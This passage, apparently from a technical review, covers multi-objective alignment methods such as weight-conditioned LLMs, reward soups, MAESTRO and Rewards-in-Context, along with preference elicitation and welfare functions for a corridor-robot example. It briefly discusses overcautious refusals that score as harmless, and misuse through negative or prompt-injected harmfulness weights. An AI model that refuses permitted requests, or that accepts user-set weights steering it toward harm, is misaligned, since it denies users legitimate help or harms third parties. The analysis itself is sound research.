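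Shi and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF with models based on Llama-2-7B. It gave a better Pareto front than parameter averaging for every pairing of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher with equal weights on all three. Separate training still did better for the pairing of harmlessness and humour. The method also has to run every model for every token. When Wang and colleagues timed a similar method with two models, it took about twice as long as running one.

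The formula also accepts weights below 0 or above 1. Shi and colleagues found that a negative weight on harmlessness made replies more harmful, even though nobody had trained a model to be harmful. Anyone who deploys such a control therefore has to limit the weights it accepts.

Other methods leave the language model unchanged and use the reward models during generation. *DeAL* (2024) describes a system that looks ahead at possible continuations and scores them with small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a designer can combine in different proportions after training. This takes extra computation, and its developers switched to a 3-billion-parameter model for their last set of experiments because of limited computing power. RMOD, which Lee and colleagues described in 2026, works without a chosen weight. At each step, it finds the weight at which the policy does worst and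 guards against that case.

### Training one model at many weights

Wang and colleagues at Google train the averaged model itself. Their method, Conditional Language Policy, keeps a separate copy of some parameters for each objective and shares the rest. As with the weight-conditioned policies described earlier, training draws a new random weight each time. The weight sets the proportions for averaging the copies before the model replies, and each update changes both the copies and the shared parameters.

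At run time, someone sets w and the program averages the copies once. The formula is the same as for parameter averaging, but the copies have been trained to work together at intermediate weights. In the toy problem, this training found the careful answer, while averaging two separately trained models did not.

Wang and colleagues tested the method only on summarization, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. It mostly beat simple averaging at intermediate weights, but simple averaging did better at the extremes, where it uses a model trained for a single objective. Copying only the attention layers, which determine how much each token influences the others, worked nearly as well as copying everything and needed about 20% of the extra memory. With another language model as the judge, this version won more often than simple averaging, by 9.5 percentage points.

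The weight can also go into the prompt, which requires no extra parameters. When Wang and colleagues tested this, the replies of a model with 60 million parameters hardly changed with the weight, but the method worked much better with a model of 770 million.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, put the weights in front of the prompt and also changed what the model maximizes:

c₁ × weighted sum − c₂ × max(0, gap − φ).

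The gap is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights themselves, φ is a tolerance, and the algorithm recomputes c₁ and c₂ during training. This makes the weight partly a target, as in the Chebyshev rule. In a small game about fishing and gathering wood, ordinary training at different weights produced agents that mostly did one or the other. A single agent trained with the new formula kept close to the requested mix. He and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on one GPU and report that it too follows weights it hadn't seen in training. Oddly, the formula can penalize a model for exceeding both targets. At equal weights of 0.5, for example, average rewards of 0.9 on both objectives leave a gap of 0.16.

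Lee and colleagues write the weights in plain English, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and focus on which weights to train on. Their method, MAESTRO, starts by drawing weights evenly, then shifts towards those at which the model currently scores worst. Fixed ways of choosing the weights were unreliable. Training mostly near equal weights worked adequately for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with a very narrow range of trade-offs.

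However, a low score can reflect a hard trade-off rather than poor training. Training the corridor robot this way would concentrate on weights near w = 2/3, where even a perfect robot scores lowest.

### Asking for scores instead of a weight

Rewards-in-Context, Yang and colleagues' method, works like the Pareto Conditioned Networks described earlier. Reward models score every reply in a dataset, and the program adds those scores to the prompt, rounded to one decimal place. The model then learns by supervised training to reproduce each reply from its scored prompt. Next, it generates 20,000 new replies for ambitious target scores, and the program drops those that fall below the threshold on every objective before training on the rest.

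At run time, the program turns the weight v on each objective into a requested score. With two objectives,

requested score = highest score, if v is at least 0.5;
requested score = lowest score + 2v × (highest − lowest), otherwise.

When the weight on harmlessness is 0.8, the program sets the target harmlessness score to its maximum and the target helpfulness score 40% of the way up its range. At a weight of 0.5, it sets both targets to their maximums, even if no reply can achieve both. Setting targets in simple proportion to the weights gave a worse Pareto front. Pareto Conditioned Networks have trouble when a good result comes from luck, but this problem doesn't arise within a reply, because the model's choice of tokens fully determines the text.

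Using Llama-2-7B and the HH-RLHF dataset, Yang and colleagues got a better Pareto front than either parameter averaging or training a separate model for each of five weights. Their method took 153 GPU hours, compared with 623 for averaging and 1,477 for separate training.

### The helpfulness and harmlessness front in 2026

Lee and colleagues got a different ranking when they compared these methods on BeaverTails, a dataset about the safety of replies. They used the same base model and two reward models as Yang and colleagues. The scores below are averages over five training runs at eleven evenly spaced weights. Panacea, another single-model method from 2024, inserts the weight into small add-on layers.

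| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

In tests by Lee and colleagues, Rewards-in-Context had a smaller hypervolume than the averaging method it had previously beaten, and it no longer had an advantage in compute. They also rescored every method's replies with reward models that had not been used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of particular reward models instead of the qualities they were supposed to measure.

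The comparison favours the method its authors developed, and some details could have helped that method. They had to write their own version of Panacea, and they ran Bone Soups without one of its steps. They also failed to reproduce MO-ODPO, a 2025 method that writes the weight into the prompt. In their version, the replies barely responded to the weight, whereas MO-ODPO's developers, who used a larger model and trained for longer, had reported a wide range of trade-offs.

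*Beyond Compromise* (2026) presents another successor. As the helpfulness weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the distributions of both scores shift in the expected direction and the replies become more detailed.

The tests that scored harmlessness all used openly available models with at most 13 billion parameters. Google has studied adjustable weights in its work on Conditional Language Policy, but that work covers research models for summarizing text, not a released assistant. These experiments don't show whether any commercial assistant offers adjustable weights.

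### Changing the limit or the definition

Someone who cares about harm may prefer to set a minimum harmlessness score. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training that maximizes one objective while keeping the others above adjustable lower bounds, and reports 1.3-billion-parameter models that beat the alternatives on both objectives. As with the robot's welfare floor, the average score can meet the bound even if one reply in a thousand gives dangerous instructions.

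*Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) leaves the definition of harm open as well. The operator supplies a safety configuration describing what the model may and may not do, and a single trained model adapts to it without further training. This might suit a publisher of crime novels and a school, which could disagree about whether a violent scene is harmful at all. No weight on a shared harmlessness score can express that disagreement. The researchers also found that instructions and examples in the prompt weren't enough to change an ordinary model's safety behaviour, so the model needs special training to follow such configurations.

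### Refusals and the people outside the conversation

Lee and colleagues give an example of what the weight does. A user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. At w = 0, the model lists deer, ducks, geese and other game. At w = 0.5, it gives a similar list and adds that the user should check local laws and get the proper licences. At w = 1, it says it can't answer the question.

The refusal resembles the robot's policy of staying out of the corridor, but it guarantees less. When the robot stays out, nobody in the corridor has to avoid it, whereas a user who is refused may find a list elsewhere and hunt without a licence. The reply at w = 0.5 tells the user about the rules, so it could do more for the animals and for other people in the woods. Whether it does depends on what the user does next, which the harmlessness score doesn't measure.

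At w = 1, the model's objective also scores a useful reply no higher than an equally harmless refusal. Setting w slightly below 1 makes the useful reply score higher, just as setting w slightly above 0 solves the similar problem for the robot.

A harmlessness score is a reward model's prediction of which replies people would judge less harmful, which is different from a measure of bystanders' welfare. Lee and colleagues describe their harmlessness objective as rewarding safety and politeness, but politeness benefits the user, who is not a bystander. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will pressure a tenant to leave before the lease ends. A courteous letter contains nothing that looks unsafe, so it could get a high harmlessness score, although the tenant could lose their home. The reward model has no information about the tenant beyond what the landlord wrote. It might still learn to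 give such letters lower scores if people had compared similar ones with the tenant in mind, but raising w only gives more weight to whatever those people noticed.

An evasive reply, such as a refusal, may also get as high a harmlessness score as a careful answer, or a higher one. Rame and colleagues note that some developers aim for harmless replies while others ask for helpful replies that don't evade the question. The examples in *Beyond Compromise* show competing models being overly cautious in sensitive conversations where the paper's own model offers constructive and empathetic advice. These few selected replies show that a model can avoid refusing, but not that anyone was better off.

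ToxiGen, which tests how often a model writes toxic text, is the closest thing to an independent measure of harm in these experiments. Shi and colleagues combined a programming model with two general assistants, one of which had trained on HH-RLHF. On its own, the programming model scored 5 for toxicity and 41.7 on a programming test. With weights of 0.75 on the programming model and 0.1 and 0.15 on the other two, toxicity fell to 0.6 and the programming score rose to 45.1. With nearly equal weights, toxicity was 0.01, but the programming score was only 22, lower than that of any of the three models alone. The toxicity score doesn't separate refusing from avoiding harm, since a model that declined every ToxiGen prompt would also score low.

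A more informative test would score each reply on whether the model refused, how useful the reply was to the user, and what was likely to happen to a particular third party. If raising w increased only the number of refusals, the weight would mostly control how often the model answers. The published fronts plot only the average scores from two reward models, so they can't show whether this happens.

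Harm can also build up over a conversation, since replies that might each look harmless could together give somebody a complete plan. A limit on total harm would need a running total, like the one the corridor robot needs for its welfare floor, but the scores in these experiments start afresh with each reply.

### When the prompt is unlike the training data

Yang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tested their models on new prompts from the same collections they had trained on. This is a weak test, because the weights have to work on whatever users type. A few results suggest that they might work less well on longer prompts. MAESTRO's lead was largest on BeaverTails, whose prompts are longer than those in HH-RLHF. Lee and colleagues think that the rest of the text in a prompt reduces the influence of a weight written there, which would make very long prompts a problem for methods that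 train the link between weight and reply less thoroughly.

They also trained a model on one pair of objectives and tested it on another by changing only the sentence that states the weights. The model covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as the original model did with the same instructions. This result is encouraging, but both pairs included helpfulness, and the prompts came from the same kind of conversation. Neither this test nor the one with new reward models involved people deliberately trying to get around the setting.

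Users can change the weight on harmfulness more easily if it is part of the prompt. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could ask for harmful scores in the prompt. They say all methods that condition on the prompt have this problem, and they recommend additional checks and filters. With parameter averaging or token-by-token combination, the program applies the weight w outside the prompt, so a user can't change it by typing a different number. However, a cleverly worded request could still get a harmful reply from the model at any value of w.

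## Who chooses the weight, and what is already fixed by then

After an agent is trained for every weight, someone still has to choose which one to use. That person can enter a weight, pick from a menu of outcomes, or answer questions while a program estimates what they want. By then, the designer has already settled a good deal, including whose welfare counts and in what units. The person choosing may also earn money from the deliveries and never use the corridor.

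### Typing in a weight

Bystander welfare has no market price, so whoever sets the weight has to invent a number, which people find hard. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, point out that people don't naturally think of how much they like a film as a number such as 0.4, and that such ratings can change with mood. People find it easier to say which of two films they prefer, and their answers are usually more consistent. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, add that people often work out their preferences only when they face the choice. A building manager who has to enter w before seeing the policies is therefore guessing, much as engineers do when they fix the weight before training.

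The number also doesn't show the breakpoints, so an interface could display the value vector that the current weight selects and the next breakpoint beside the dial. At w = 0.55, it would show 8 deliveries and 6 units of welfare, with the next breakpoint at 0.67. The manager would then be choosing between outcomes, which a menu lets them do directly.

### Choosing from a menu

A menu lists each policy's value vector but not the weight. The corridor robot's menu is easy to read because it has only four rows and two columns, but menus quickly get harder to read as objectives are added. In their survey of methods for helping people choose among solutions to multi-objective problems, Osika and colleagues say that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of solutions and that even three or four objectives can be overwhelming.

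Charts help, but they get harder to read as the number of solutions and objectives grows. A parallel coordinates plot gives each objective its own vertical axis and draws each solution as a line that crosses all of them. When there are hundreds of lines, they are hard to tell apart. Software can highlight the best solution for each objective, but these are the extremes, like Rush and Stay out, and may suit nobody. Scatter plots compare two objectives at a time, so a robot with a task score and ten separately scored bystanders would need 55 of them to cover every pair. Osika and colleagues cite an experiment by Bianchi Dy and three co-authors, who compared the four most common kinds of chart and found a limit to how many dimensions a person can consider at once.

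A program can also shorten the menu by grouping similar solutions, or by deriving simple rules that separate the solutions somebody likes from those they reject. Grouping by score can put together solutions that behave quite differently, such as the submarine policies that headed for opposite sides of the map.

The numbers on a menu are also predictions. Yield's welfare score of 6 may be right for an ordinary day but far too high when a conference fills the corridor. Planners with this problem test each solution in many possible futures, without claiming to know how likely each one is, and look for solutions that perform well in most of them. A menu for the corridor could list each policy's scores on a quiet day and on a crowded one.

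In their survey, Osika and colleagues found few systematic studies of who chooses from these menus, what help they need and when they need it. The choice could be made by one official, a committee or a city council, but most of the tools are meant for researchers and engineers. Many tools rely on their developers' assumptions about these users.

### Answering questions

The third approach is to ask people to compare outcomes and infer their utility functions from the answers. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that each person's choices follow, with some random error, a utility function the person can't write down. They estimate this function iteratively with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the utility of every outcome and how uncertain each estimate is.

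1. Pick the outcome with the greatest expected improvement over the best one so far. This favours outcomes that look good and outcomes about which little is known.
2. Ask the person to compare it with outcomes they have already seen.
3. Update the estimate.

The program shows only outcomes that some policy can achieve, because impossible ones could raise false hopes.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared several kinds of question. In a pairwise comparison, the person picks the better of two outcomes, then compares it with a new one in the next round. In ranking, the person inserts each new outcome into an ordered list. In clustering, the person picks one best outcome and sorts the rest into groups, such as good and bad.

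With simulated users who judged outcomes on five objectives, ranking and clustering found better outcomes than pairwise comparison, and the gap was largest when the users made many errors. Because more of any objective is always better, the researchers also added comparisons, which no user saw, with the best and worst conceivable outcomes. The program started by assuming that all objectives count equally. This helped at first but hurt results later, so the program dropped the assumption after five questions.

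The advantage of ranking shrank with real people. Fifty participants, recruited online, compared job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. In the minute they had for each kind of question, they answered on average about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. All three kinds led to offers of similar quality. Participants most often felt that the program understood them when it asked pairwise questions, but most preferred ranking as a tool, and clustering was the least popular.

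However, each participant read a description of an imaginary job seeker and answered for that person instead of for themselves, which let the researchers calculate how good each offer was. The study therefore tested whether people can convey a preference they already know, which is easier than working out what they think about harm to strangers.

The researchers also tried the method on a real decision, in which two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam chose among 75 signal settings for one of the city's busiest areas, with 11 objectives for delays and queues. With pairwise questions, the experts answered 22 and 20 before they were satisfied, and they chose different settings. With ranking, they answered 8 and 12 and chose the same one. Both preferred ranking. Two people are too few to show that ranking produces agreement, and no one could check whether the shared choice was the better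 one, since the experts' true preferences were unknown.

The program's assumptions about people's preferences matter when their answers don't fit a weighted sum. Suppose the manager prefers Wait to Yield and also prefers Wait to Stay out. No bystander weight fits both answers, so a program that discards every weight that conflicts with an answer has none left. A Gaussian process can fit both because it can represent curved utility functions.

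*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) handles contradictory answers by assuming that people make mistakes. Its program keeps a probability distribution over the parameters of the utility function and revises it after each pairwise answer. For example, suppose every weight from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely and the manager answers correctly nine times out of ten. If the manager says they prefer Yield to Stay out, the probability that w is below two thirds rises from 67% to 95%. If they later say the opposite, it returns to 67%. Bourdache and colleagues tested the method only numerically. It copes well with occasional mistakes, but if the manager really wants Wait and the program fits a weighted sum, it will treat the manager's considered answers as mistakes too.

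### What the designer has already settled

All three approaches start from policies and scores that somebody else has prepared. In the workflow that Hayes and colleagues recommend, the designer first collects what is known about the user's preferences and decides whether the agent may act at random. These decisions determine which policies training has to produce, and the user then chooses among those policies. If the designer decides that a weighted sum is good enough, users are never offered Wait, no matter how many of them would have chosen it.

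The scale of the scores matters just as much. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues ask in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* whether a self-driving car that hits a piece of street furniture should lose 10 points, 100 or 1,000,000. The problem doesn't determine the answer, so the designer picks a number. That choice is still arbitrary when the objectives are kept separate, because the number sets the units that the weight multiplies.

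Suppose the corridor robot's designer doubles every welfare score in a software update. Rush now earns (10, 0), Yield (8, 12) and Stay out (0, 20). The robot switches from Rush to Yield at w = 1/7 instead of 1/4, and from Yield to Stay out at 1/2 instead of 2/3. If a manager had set the dial to 0.55 and left it there, the robot would have yielded to people before the update. Afterwards, Yield scores 10.2 and Stay out scores 11, so the robot stays out and deliveries stop. Moving the dial to 0.38 in the same update would have kept the old behaviour.

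The designer's choice of whose welfare to score can change which policies are available at deployment. Suppose two people use the corridor, a staff member who is used to the robot and a visitor who isn't, and the welfare score has always been the average of their individual scores.

| Policy | Task | Staff member | Visitor | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield | 8 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
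| Wait | 4 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Stay out | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The next table shows the range of weights at which each policy is best under a weighted sum, and which policy is chosen when the weight is set to 0.55.

| What the designer scores | Rush | Yield | Wait | Stay out | At w = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.67 | never | 0.67 to 1 | Yield |
| Average welfare, doubled | 0 to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.5 | never | 0.5 to 1 | Stay out |
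| Average welfare, halved | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 | never | 0.8 to 1 | Yield |
| The staff member only | 0 to 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.89 | never | 0.89 to 1 | Yield |
| The visitor only | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.57 | 0.57 to 1 | Wait |

If the designer scores only the staff member, Yield beats Wait on both objectives. Wait is then no longer on the Pareto front, so no utility function applied later can select it, and the visitor never finds out that it was possible. If the designer scores only the visitor, Wait becomes the best policy for some weighted sums. A designer might score only the staff member without meaning harm, for instance because the visitors had gone home and only staff filled in the questionnaire.

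The designer also decides which weights the dial offers. If the dial starts above 0.25, the manager can't select Rush. If it stops below two thirds, the manager can't select Stay out, the policy the visitor likes best. If it runs from 0.3 to 0.6, every setting gives Yield. A manager who never touches the dial gets the designer's default. A default of 0.5 is inside Yield's range at first, but after the doubling it falls exactly on the breakpoint, and whether the robot delivers depends on chance in training.

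Mannion and colleagues suggest a way to make the units less arbitrary. The reward for an event would be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and people would decide separately how good or bad the event is. The corridor robot could count the times it makes somebody step aside. The manager would then have to decide how many parcels are worth one such incident, a question they can at least understand. But somebody still has to list the events, and a polite sidestep and a leap out of the way count the same unless the designer lists them separately.

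### Who should hold the dial

Hayes and colleagues want to take the decision away from engineers, at least when it is important. In their example of a reservoir, farmers downstream need stored water while people on the shore fear floods. They want a local council or government to choose from the finished set of policies. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, would likewise leave the final decision to the system's user.

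A council answers to both the farmers and the people on the shore, but a delivery robot's user is whoever runs the deliveries. Suppose the engineers would have fixed w at 0.5, which gives Yield. A delivery firm that earns money on every parcel could instead set w to 0.1 and get Rush. The welfare of the people in the corridor, who cannot change w, would then fall from 6 to 0. In the apology experiment too, the robot changed its behaviour only when its user was upset.

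An example from Vamplew and colleagues shows the same problem, although they offer it as an advantage of choosing late. A mining company can carry on as usual or gamble on exploratory digging, which might yield far more but could leave it unable to supply its customers. The utility is

value of what the company digs up − (penalty + h), if it breaks its contracts,

and without the subtraction if it doesn't. The term h is the cost of the damage to the company's reputation. Since h is hard to estimate, the agent learns a policy for each of many values, and the management picks one. Say the gamble brings in 30 more than normal operations, but always breaks the contracts, for a penalty of 20. A management that puts h below 10 will gamble. The customers' losses count only as far as they cost the company money or reputation, and the people who choose h are the ones who gain from a low value.

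This objection is strong, but it doesn't show that engineers would choose a better weight. They work for the manufacturer, whose customers are delivery firms, so the weight they fix may also favour deliveries. A fixed weight does have a practical advantage, because a regulator can test the robot once, whereas an adjustable weight can differ in every building.

An adjustable agent can also be misused. Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could set a caring coefficient to deliberately reduce other people's wellbeing, and that separate coefficients allow unequal treatment, fair or unfair. No weight between 0 and 1 rewards the corridor robot for harming people, and Rush harms them only as a side effect. But a network that predicts bystander welfare separately also predicts which actions would lower it most, so anyone who can edit the formula could make the robot favor those actions by putting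 a minus sign in front of w. The set of policies is also a risk, because Rush remains available even if the first owner never selects it.

One reply from defenders of late choice is to limit the range of weights, so that engineers or a regulator rule out the worst policies and the user chooses among the rest. With the original scores, a minimum weight of 0.3 removes Rush with a little to spare. That minimum fails if an urgent parcel raises Rush's task score to 15, which makes Rush best at every weight up to 0.54, or if an update halves the welfare scores, which makes Rush best up to 0.4. A limit on outcomes, such as a welfare floor of 5, would still exclude Rush in the first case. In the second, the floor would have to be halved along with the scores, or Stay out would be the only policy left. Either kind of limit returns part of the decision to the people who set it.

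Another reply is to keep a record of every choice. Separate objectives make the record more informative. Mannion and colleagues point out that the agent can report what it expected on each objective and show that its action followed from the preferences somebody had set. An injured pedestrian could then find out who chose Rush and what they knew about it. The record would need to include the value vectors as well as the weight, since a weight of 0.55 leads to Yield in one version of the software and Stay out in another. It would help only after the harm, and only if somebody outside the firm can read it.

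The firm could also share the decision. The owner might be free to raise the weight on welfare but need the agreement of someone who represents the pedestrians to lower it. Osika and colleagues describe a far larger case on the Nile, where Ethiopia's upstream dam could threaten the water supply of Egypt and Sudan. The three countries need to agree on monthly releases from four reservoirs over 20 years. Unlike these states, the visitor in the corridor can't negotiate and doesn't know that there is anything to negotiate about.

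### Voting on the policies

One way to include the people affected is to let them vote. Vamplew and colleagues, in an overview of how multi-objective methods could serve people with different values, suggest that an agent could learn a set of Pareto-optimal policies and people could then choose among them through a consultation or a vote. They warn that this takes time and that every voting system has known weaknesses.

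The corridor shows two of these weaknesses. Suppose the parcel's recipient, the staff member and the visitor each have one vote and vote for whatever is best for themselves. Stay out beats every other policy by two votes to one. The staff member is 1 unit better off under Stay out than under Yield, and the recipient is 8 units worse off, but the vote ignores the size of gains and losses. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) reports that Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia have studied rules of this kind, which use people's rankings instead of the size of their gains.

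The other weakness is that the result depends on who may vote. If the voters agree on the scores and differ only in the weight they favour, the voter with the middle weight is on the winning side of every vote between two policies. If three of five voters are mostly waiting for parcels and favour w = 0.2, and the other two walk down the corridor and favour 0.9, Rush wins by three to two. With several separate welfare scores there may be no stable winner, because one majority can prefer Yield to Wait, another Wait to Stay out, and a third Stay out to Yield.

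### Welfare functions

A social welfare function replaces the vote with a formula. It takes one score for each person affected and returns a single number for the group, and the agent picks the policy with the highest number. Vamplew and colleagues describe two that researchers have used with vector rewards. The generalised Gini welfare function sorts the scores from lowest to highest and computes

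ω₁ × lowest + ω₂ × second lowest + … + ω_d × highest,

where each ω is smaller than the one before, so that people who do badly count for more. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the scores,

(v₁ × v₂ × … × v_d)^(1/d).

The table compares them with the plain average and with the lowest individual score for the recipient, the staff member and the visitor. The Gini weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

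| Policy | Recipient, staff member, visitor | Average | Gini | Nash | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10, 0, 0 | 3.33 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield | 8, 9, 3 | 6.67 | 5.1 | 6.00 | 3 |
| Wait | 4, 8, 7 | 6.33 | 5.3 | 6.07 | 4 |
| Stay out | 0, 10, 10 | 6.67 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four rules choose Wait, which no weighted sum of the task score and the average welfare can select. The fourth rule, the average, ties Yield with Stay out. It counts three people equally, which puts one third of the weight on the recipient and two thirds on the two pedestrians, the same as setting w to two thirds. With four pedestrians and the same average welfare, the weight would be 0.8 and the robot would stay out. Under this rule, the number of people on the list determines the weight.

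Someone still has to choose the weights in the Gini rule. Moving from Yield to Wait raises the lowest score by 1 and lowers each of the other two by 1, so Wait wins only if the lowest score gets more than half of the total weight. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, Yield wins by 6.25 to 6.05. An extended version of the rule also gives some people priority, which might suit a hospital where patients share the corridor with staff, but someone has to decide who gets priority.

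Nash welfare solves the rescaling problem. If the designer doubles the pedestrians' scores, every policy's result rises by the same factor and the ranking stays the same, which is why some researchers recommend it. But the ranking still depends on where the designer sets zero. If the designer adds 5 to all the visitor's scores, perhaps because being frightened seems better than being hit, Yield's result rises to 8.32 and Wait's only to 7.27, so the robot switches to Yield. Penalties cause a worse problem, because multiplying two negative scores gives a positive one, so two injured pedestrians could look like a success. All the scores therefore have to be positive.

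These rules also assume that each person's welfare is a single number comparable with other people's. Vamplew et al. and Mannion et al. both describe a more flexible version, in which the agent scores shared objectives, such as speed, noise and safety. Each person has their own utility function over these objectives, and the Gini function combines the utilities. The visitor could then care mainly about noise and the staff member about delays. Because the policies cover many trade-offs, the agent can adapt if someone's preferences change. In 2024, Vamplew et al. knew of no agent that worked this way.

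Such an agent would need data on what different people value. The best dataset Vamplew and colleagues could find was PRISM, which records how people from a range of countries rate language models' replies and how much they care about qualities such as safety and creativity. It is entirely in English, and its participants are online workers. They converse with the models themselves, so the dataset would give little evidence of what a third party, like the tenant in the landlord's letter, would want.

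### A short list for many welfare functions

People may disagree about the welfare function as much as about the weight. Kim and colleagues deal with this by covering many functions at once. They use a family called generalised p-means,

( (v₁^p + v₂^p + … + v_N^p) / N )^(1/p),

where N is the number of people. At p = 1 this is the average. As p approaches 0 it becomes Nash welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lowest individual score. A lower p therefore means more concern for whoever does worst. The family treats everyone alike, never penalises a gain to anybody and doesn't depend on a common change of units. Kim and colleagues note that it is the only family that satisfies several standard requirements of this kind.

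Choosing p is also hard, because a small change in p can lead to a very different policy. They think a Pareto front doesn't help much, because it is typically large and doesn't show how to weigh one group against another. They propose a portfolio, a short list of policies that includes, for every p up to 1, at least one that scores at least a share α of the best possible. If α is 0.9, someone choosing from the list can get within 10% of the best score for any such p.

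The algorithm works upwards from a very low p.

1. Start at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α), below which one policy is good enough for every p. For three people and α = 0.9, this is about −10.4.
2. Find the best policy at the current p and add it to the list.
3. Search for a higher p up to which this policy still reaches the share α, by solving the problem at trial values of p and halving the interval.
4. Move to that p and repeat from step 2 until p reaches 1.

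The search needs few trial values because a policy's p-mean never falls as p rises. If a policy's score at one p is at least α times the best score at a higher p, the policy is good enough for every p in between. Kim and colleagues proved that the length of the list grows only with ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. Adding more people doesn't lengthen the list and hardly increases the number of problems to solve. The method works whether the welfare function applies to average totals or to each run separately.

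They tested it in three settings, each with a fixed collection of policies trained beforehand. The first was a simulated taxi serving four routes, the second was the division of aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and the third was a health programme in India whose staff phone a limited number of mothers each week to keep them engaged. The table shows the share of the best score that each list guaranteed at its worst p.

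| Setting | Policies on the list | Portfolio algorithm | Same number of policies picked at random | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.609 | 43 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 0.545 | 7 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 44 |

A version that needs less computation solves only as many problems as there are policies on the list, and it reached 0.921, 0.938 and 0.92 at the same sizes. The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the best policy at each p, which the learner in the taxi task didn't always do. A taxi list of eight policies reached only 0.87, below the target of 0.9.

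A short list of policies is much easier to discuss than a Pareto front. In the health programme, the three policies on the list favoured different age groups and levels of education, and staff could see who would gain from each. But the staff, not the mothers, would still choose, and the method does not determine which of the three to use.

A list that covers every welfare function can also leave out a policy that people would want to consider, and whoever sets α decides how much can be left out. For the three people affected by the corridor robot, Wait is best for every p below about 0.16, and Yield is best from there to p = 1, where it ties with Stay out. Wait still reaches 95% of the best score at p = 1, and a larger share at every lower p, so a portfolio with α = 0.95 needs to contain only Wait. People choosing from that portfolio would not see that Yield delivers twice as many parcels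 as Wait but leaves the visitor with a score of 3 instead of 7.
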